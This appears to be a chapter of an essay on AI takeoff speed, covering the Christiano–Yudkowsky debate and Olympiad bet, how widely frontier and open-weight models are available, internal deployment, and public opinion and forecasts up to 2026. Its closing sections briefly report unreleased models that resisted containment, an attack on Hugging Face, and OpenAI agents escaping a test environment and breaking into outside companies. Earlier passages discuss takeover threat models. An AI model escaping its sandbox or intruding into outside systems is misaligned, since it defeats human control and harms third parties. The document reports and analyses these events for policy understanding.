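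AI Impacts also checked the history of the world economy against a general form of Christiano's test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for any time when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases:

- **Between 4,000 and 3,000 BC:** output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
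- **Between 10,000 and 4,000 BC:** output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. This appears to coincide with the start of farming.

By this measure, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff would therefore be rare but would have precedents, although estimates for such early periods are sparse and the second case is less certain than the first. Because the second case may be linked to farming, it is more relevant than a single example from thousands of years of growth would normally be. People who expect an intelligence explosion are predicting a change at least that large.

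### Losing control before output accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that search, argued in 2020 that output was the wrong thing to watch. He cared most about the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come well before a machine takes over, for example if less advanced AI systems have already made events go badly wrong. He expected people to lose influence gradually, though for simplicity he spoke of the point as a single day.

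More capable AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and come after different delays. Companies have to turn AI into products and persuade customers to reorganise their work around them, while an AI that wanted control would only need to neutralise its opponents. Since nothing requires the two to happen at the same time, Kokotajlo thought anyone who expected them to coincide should have to explain why.

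His historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still growing at roughly its ancient pace, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Christiano had once compared slow takeoff to the industrial revolution happening 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years, and the losing side would have lost control before the growth statistics looked unusual.

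Kokotajlo admitted that the comparison was far from perfect and that people could find others. Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than they could earlier inventions. One reader, citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, argued that the delay could be longer because technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required such expensive reorganisation that they could reduce output at first.

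The public could still learn a lot about AI before output accelerates. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, companies demonstrate economically valuable AI several years before anyone builds an AI that could take control, but the earlier AI spreads too slowly to affect world output. He therefore wanted to define slow takeoff by more direct signs, including whether there were warning shots and how well people understood the risk. The hopeful forecast depends more closely on these signs than on output, but Kokotajlo accepted that they are harder to measure.

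### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to make predictions that could be tested before the end of the world, but they found this surprisingly hard. Yudkowsky thought that his own story looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano's had smooth growth all the way. Both would therefore predict the near future by extending current trends. They disagreed most clearly about whether world output would double over a four-year period before the end, but if Yudkowsky was right, he would have little or no time to collect on a bet.

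Christiano later suggested that AI revenue could serve as evidence about takeoff speed before takeoff happens. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff thinks that AI's yearly economic impact before takeoff will stop growing somewhere between 10 million and 10 trillion dollars, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Once AI reaches 1 billion dollars a year, roughly where Christiano expected it to be in 2023, two of the six steps are ruled out, so the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At 100 billion dollars, four are ruled out and the factor is 3. Someone who began with a 30 percent probability of fast takeoff would then be at about 12 percent.

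Another researcher objected that fast takeoff makes no such prediction. A theory about future AGI need not predict the revenue of today's chatbots, just as nobody faults the law of conservation of energy for not predicting how quickly tritium decays. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must at least believe that weaker systems will not transform the world first, so growing revenue has to count against their view at some point. He is right about that, but how much it counts depends on how high they expected revenue to go. Someone who always expected AI to become as important as the internet and then level off has little reason to change their mind when revenue reaches 100 billion dollars.

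### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question they disagreed on that would be settled sooner. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, who have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. About 8 percent of them win gold. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if an AI won gold in 2024. Christiano initially put the probability at about 1 percent.

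Christiano then looked at old problems and medal thresholds and raised his estimate considerably. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final odds that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8 percent and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. They bet credibility rather than money.

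There was some confusion over the deadline, though it did not matter in the end. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano explained on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge the bet by the July 2025 contest, and that he would probably have given 10 percent to a version lasting until December.

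Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, whose answers were graded by three former medallists. A reader's comment under the original bet says that Christiano confirmed the result and the market paid out, so Yudkowsky won on the gold medal question. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was consistent with Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem.

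Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow, smooth growth of models does. Calculating from the odds gives a similar figure. If a gold medal is 16 percent likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff and 8 percent likely in one heading for a slow takeoff, then a gold medal doubles the odds of a fast takeoff, which raises a probability of 30 percent to 46 percent.

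But Christiano had listed reasons why the bet was a poor test of their theories. There was almost no past trend in Olympiad performance to extend. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a sudden improvement would be weak evidence about crowded and profitable fields, where he expected smooth progress. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for only a few hours. Their odds of 16 and 8 percent were quick guesses about mathematics and did not come from a model of takeoff.

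The details of the result further weaken it as evidence of a jump. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, though experts had to translate the problems for them and the computation took two to three days. A worse version therefore did come first, a year earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the 2025 contest was unusually lopsided. On a difficulty scale used by Evan Chen, the American team's coach, the five solved problems scored between 5 and 25, while the sixth scored 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest in May, and its 2024 systems had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the new models were more reliable, but that the contest had given them little chance to show new abilities.

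The result is more useful as evidence about forecasting. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes median predictions for the first AI gold medal. In July 2021 the median was 2043, a year later it was 2029, and by July 2024 it was 2026. Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the fastest 10 percent of what he had expected. AI has since gone far beyond school competitions and proved famous open conjectures. AI improved at Olympiad problems in visible steps and still reached gold many years before most forecasters had expected, so people can watch a technology improve gradually and still badly misjudge how much time they have.

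Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's result had surprised many of its own researchers because it used techniques they had only recently developed. The public could read the model's proofs but could not use the model, which OpenAI described as experimental. The company said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

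## 2019 to 2026: who can use the strongest systems

The hopeful forecast's third condition is that many people can use weaker AI, so that they find out for themselves what it can do and how it goes wrong. Reading an unreleased model's output is not enough. Companies largely decide whether this condition is met, because they choose which models to release, to whom and how soon, though governments have sometimes overruled them.

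### From GPT-2 to a billion users

In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, followed by larger ones over the next few months and the full model in November. It now calls this "outsized caution". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, disagrees. He argues that publishing GPT-2 in stages was already an example of the step-by-step approach OpenAI now favours, and that many safety experts welcomed it given what people knew then. Nobody could be sure in early 2019 that GPT-2 was as harmless as it looks today, and finding out took a delay of only nine months.

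When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let approved developers send it requests. Most people still reach the strongest models through a company's servers. This lets the company watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model, which it cannot do once people have their own copies.

ChatGPT made this kind of access easy in November 2022 because it was free and needed no programming. By 2026 more than a billion people, roughly one in eight, were using AI. Judged only by the number of users, the third condition has clearly held for AI in general.

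The best models are less widely available. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists five subscription plans that include the company's most capable generally available model, from Pro to Enterprise, and lists no free plan. Developers pay 8 dollars for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) they send to the model and 40 dollars for every million it writes. A long conversation costs little at these prices, but the most impressive uses can be expensive. Anthropic says the model can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand copies working on parts of a task. If a thousand copies each wrote 100,000 tokens, the output alone would cost 4,000 dollars, so people who have used only free chatbots have probably never seen AI work this way.

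### The argument for gradual release

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* why it released models step by step. It argued that developers should learn from weaker systems first, because what seems right in theory often turns out strangely in practice. It also argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adjust the economy and write rules.

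Developers can learn from their users even if releases come close together. The public and governments learn more slowly, so they need both access and time between releases.

The main objection is that releasing a model may shorten that time. Rivals learn from a successful product what is possible and what customers will pay for, and the revenue helps fund the next model. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. I. J. Good had hoped that impressive early machines would attract larger grants, and ChatGPT had a similar effect on a much larger scale. In its 2023 post, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the drawbacks that might make it change its policy of continuous release.

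A company could avoid this by keeping its models secret, but its rivals might still race towards the same goal, and the public would then lose the experience without gaining any time. We can't tell which effect is larger, because we can't observe how the years since 2022 would have gone without ChatGPT. The objection is strongest when a release reveals something competitors had not expected, and weaker when they already have similar systems.

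Competition also makes it harder for one company to hold back. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute involved military customers, so it is only indirect evidence about public releases. OpenAI still slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September it was preparing to release the model broadly. A delay of weeks may be enough to add safeguards, but it gives the public little extra time to adapt.

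### Models that anyone can download

Some developers give up control over access by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. The timeline in *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* calls LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier. Every model Lambert lists for 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral, while all four listed for 2026 came from Chinese companies.

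Open weights let people use AI where no company sees a market. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

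The strongest open-weight models are far too large to run on a consumer graphics card. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up more than a terabyte of memory. Most people use such models through a hosting company. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer card trail the best AI by a year or less.

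Hosted open-weight models can also be much cheaper. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models through simulated cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long run at about 85 dollars for either of two Anthropic models, 46 dollars for the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, so these are not prices for equally capable models.

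### How far behind they are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a public closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

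The lag has not changed much over two years. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate.

Some comparisons find a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private tests may be the better guide, though there were only eight. Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. No model reliably met its standards, but Mantell and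 Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. A model three months behind on a general index can therefore be further behind at ordinary work.

The gap is also larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cybersecurity tests. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

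AISI had estimated a somewhat smaller gap in July, of four to seven months. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February, but on the network attacks it did only about as well as one from the previous November. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

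A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Firefox's makers publish security fixes before users receive them, and a published fix reveals the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### What a three-month lag means

A lag of three months sounds short, but how much it matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every D months. If open-weight models follow the same path L months later, the best public model is ahead by a factor of

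2^(L/D)

If capability doubles once a year, a three-month lag puts the best public model ahead of the open-weight model by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2. When the best public model can do ten-hour tasks, the open-weight model can do tasks of about eight and a half hours. If capability doubles every month, the same lag gives a factor of 2³, or 8, and the open-weight model can do tasks of only an hour and a quarter. The table also includes a lag of six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity.

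| Capability doubles every | Gap after a lag of 3 months | Gap after a lag of 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 5.5 months | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 91-fold |

Mozilla made a similar calculation with real data on task length. It found that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about twelve hours, so an open-weight model released alongside it would have had the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours. At that pace, people who use open-weight models get a fairly good idea of what the best public models can do. If capability doubled every month, they would get a poor idea even with the same lag.

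The same applies to preparation. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the strongest closed models before attackers can run equally strong ones without safeguards. A three-month lag gives defenders the same amount of time however fast AI progresses, but if capability doubled every month, the best models would become eight times as capable while defenders prepared for today's.

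The formula also assumes that the followers keep pace. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That projection is doubtful because the average lag in Epoch AI's data grew slightly over roughly the same period.

An intelligence explosion could have the opposite effect if the leading company used its best model to speed up research and nobody else had one as good. Suppose everyone's capability doubles yearly and the followers are three months behind. The leader then starts doubling every month, while the followers continue at the old rate. After three months, the leader is eight times as capable as the followers, who would need three years to reach that level. Followers can partly catch up by training on a stronger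 model's answers, but they need access to those answers, which would be much harder to get if the leader stopped releasing its models.

### One model with two levels of access

Companies can now release a restricted version of a model to the public while giving selected users a less restricted one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards send questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average at the June launch.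 Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

The current versions work in the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is available to all users and that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In most Claude applications, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers questions that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers those its biology safeguards flag.

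Fable's users therefore get almost the full model for most work. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. But they do not see the model's strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology, which are among those that most worry governments. They can read about these abilities because Anthropic publishes Mythos's scores. Restricting access is a sensible way to prevent misuse, but it weakens the claim that people will understand the dangers of AI from using it themselves. In these areas they have to rely on what the developer and a few approved organisations tell them.

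Customers can also lose access to the public version. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5. Customers had no copies to fall back on, though they would have had them with an open-weight model.

Other developers have adopted similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says everyone should be able to use AI as much as they need. But when the company announced Astra's broad release, it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, Axios' *A Chinese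 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. GLM-5.3 is now open-weight, so those partners had only a temporary head start.

Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that there is little point in restricting Mythos when freely available models are catching up. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

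The restriction therefore gave defenders about five months in which few others could use an equally capable model. That advantage was never going to last much longer unless the open-weight developers fell behind or stopped publishing. This is mixed news for the hopeful forecast, because abilities that companies restrict still reach the public within months, but without safeguards that anyone can enforce.

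### Models that stay inside the company

These lags are measured from the day a company releases a model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models may be further behind the best private models than behind the best public ones. If a company's private models were three months ahead of its public ones, a three-month lag would become six. A six-month lag would be a gap of about 1.4-fold with yearly doubling and 64-fold with monthly doubling.

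Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, pointed out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that researchers outside the companies know least about the systems that companies use only internally. Apollo acknowledged that it too lacked information about this internal use.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three differences between internal and public use. A company may configure its internal model differently, give it privileged access to the company's systems and use it for work where mistakes matter more. When a public product fails, customers and journalists notice, and their pressure often leads the company to improve it. Nobody outside the company can apply this pressure to a private model. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a system.

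Anthropic gave an unusually clear example in August 2026, when it reported that an unreleased system, Model 2, had brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Staff used it and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. A private model can help a company with its research while the public knows almost nothing about it, even if the model is not part of a secret plan.

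By November the gap seemed larger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had private models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

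Mills's sources are anonymous and don't quantify the gap, but some evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. Unreleased models also caused serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company's model can therefore harm outsiders who have never had the chance to use it.

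OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even when this costs it money. Anthropic's first point matters for an intelligence explosion because a company that withholds a model prevents outsiders from misusing it but can still use it to build the next one. The public would then stop gaining experience with the strongest systems just as those systems became most useful for AI research.

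Some people in the industry see a compromise in which companies offer outsiders their best models only through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. Customers would benefit from the results and see some of what the models can do. But they would have much less chance to discover unexpected behaviour, which is one of the main things OpenAI hoped to learn about from release in 2023.

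Both companies have also begun to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from the evaluation group METR would have access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

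These evaluators can see private models and know what to look for, so a few of them may learn more about a dangerous system than millions of ordinary users would. They cannot entirely replace those users, because a small team will not try as many things. How much warning they give also depends on how quickly they can publish. If capability doubled every month, a report published two months late would describe systems a quarter as capable as those the company was already using.

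## 2022 to 2026: public understanding and response

The hopeful forecast's last condition is that people learn the right lesson from living with weaker AI in time. People have now had chatbots for four years, which is long enough to check what they have learned and whether anyone has acted on it. Most surveys that repeat the same questions are American. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports lower concern in many of 24 other countries than in the United States, so American figures may overstate how worried people are elsewhere.

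### Concern came before experience

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times, in nearly the same words, how they feel about AI becoming more common in everyday life. They can answer that concern outweighs excitement, that excitement outweighs concern, or that they feel both equally. The 2021 version began by explaining what AI programs do, so its results are slightly less comparable. The latest round, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

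| Survey date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly all of the rise in concern came in the next eight months. Personal experience can't explain much of the rise, because only 18 percent of U.S. adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). By February 2026 the figure had grown to 44 percent, while concern had stayed almost the same.

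Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern about AI among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Younger adults use chatbots more, so experience with the technology may have made them more concerned. The job market may also have contributed, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years.

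The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good also fell and then rose, from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 2025 figure alone could have suggested that people were getting used to the technology.

Many of the worries pollsters measure have little to do with an intelligence explosion. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's likely effect on six areas of life. The most common concern was privacy, where 69 percent expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online at 61 percent and jobs at 58 percent. The worry about jobs is often about other people's jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71 percent of adults expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs, but Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found only 30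 percent of workers concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 24 percent in 2023.

The largest recent change in the Annenberg surveys was in opposition to building new data centres nearby, which rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. Expectations of AI's overall effect on the country barely moved. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in the sample probably doesn't explain the rise. Opinion may have shifted so quickly because data centres are local and visible. Whatever the objectors' reasons, local opposition could slow AI development by limiting computing power.

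Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent of adults think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. People can hold the first view without having heard that AI might speed up its own development, but the finding does mean that many voters would agree with a politician who wanted to slow AI down.

### What users know

Estimates of how many Americans use AI depend on how the question is worded. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49 percent use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. In an Annenberg survey, 79 percent said they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. The share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives also fell quickly, from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

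Much of this use shows people little about what the strongest systems can do. Adults most commonly use chatbots to search for information, which 42 percent do. Only 6 percent use Claude, and many of the most capable models require a subscription or are available only inside the companies that develop them.

About half of American adults have heard a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed a survey of 2,301 adults from August 2025 and found that 86 percent correctly said chatbots write text and answer questions, with little variation between demographic groups.

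People do worse on harder questions about AI. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers asked 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026 to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48 percent, about what guessing would produce if the only options were "accurate" and "inaccurate". Daily users averaged 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that use seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages are less certain, but the one-point gap between daily users and the overall average is evidence against the idea that people learn how AI works by using it.

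Users can also misjudge their own work. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which people answered 20 questions with AI's help. They were right that the AI had improved their scores, but they thought they had answered about 17 questions correctly, when the average was about 13.

Heavy users of AI are more hopeful about it than other people, though not about everything. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Forty-four percent of heavy users expected a positive effect on education, compared with 14 percent of non-users. But the two groups were almost equally pessimistic about jobs and privacy. Using AI may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may choose to use it more, but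 neither explanation would show that heavy users judge AI's abilities better.

Gallup asked more directly about ability, having Americans in 2023 and 2026 compare AI with people at tasks such as driving, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as people, and very few thought it was better. The public may be right about some of these tasks, since a system that can prove theorems may still be a poor recruiter. But public opinion of AI's abilities moved by a few points over three years in which AI went from making elementary arithmetic mistakes to solving famous mathematical problems.

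In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, a slight majority of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected. It also developed faster than professional forecasters had expected.

### Forecasts that came due

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to eighteen months.

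| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

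Todd had expected faster progress than most on both tests, so the typical forecaster was even further off. He had expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close more than three years early. Forecasts were furthest off about original research. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027.

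He offers two explanations for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. If a model's score doubles every six months, it might go from 2 percent to 4, 8 and then 16 percent over a year and a half, which looks unimpressive, and then reach 64 percent a year later. An observer who expected it to keep gaining a few points at a time would be badly surprised, even though the trend had not changed.

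Company leaders' forecasts were among the most accurate, which is a reason not to dismiss them as sales talk. The leaders have money at stake, but they also see unreleased models. However, Todd's comparison covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress, and optimists would have looked much worse if progress had slowed.

Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Someone who followed AI only through economic statistics would have seen little reason for alarm in the same months that AI exceeded nearly everyone's expectations in mathematics.

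### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

Experts began warning the public soon after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, according to a New York Times report quoted in techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and continued to build stronger models.

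In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains why warnings like these had so little effect on policy. He writes that people inside the industry could see where the trend was heading, but anyone who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something closer to a new consumer app. Even officials who wanted to act would have struggled to write good rules for effects that had not yet appeared. Safety advocates therefore asked mostly for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports.

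His account points to a weakness in the hopeful forecast. Policymakers have plenty of time to act while AI is weak, but they see little reason to until the technology impresses them, and by then much of that time has gone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes three events from that year. On 7 April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which pushed the White House into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

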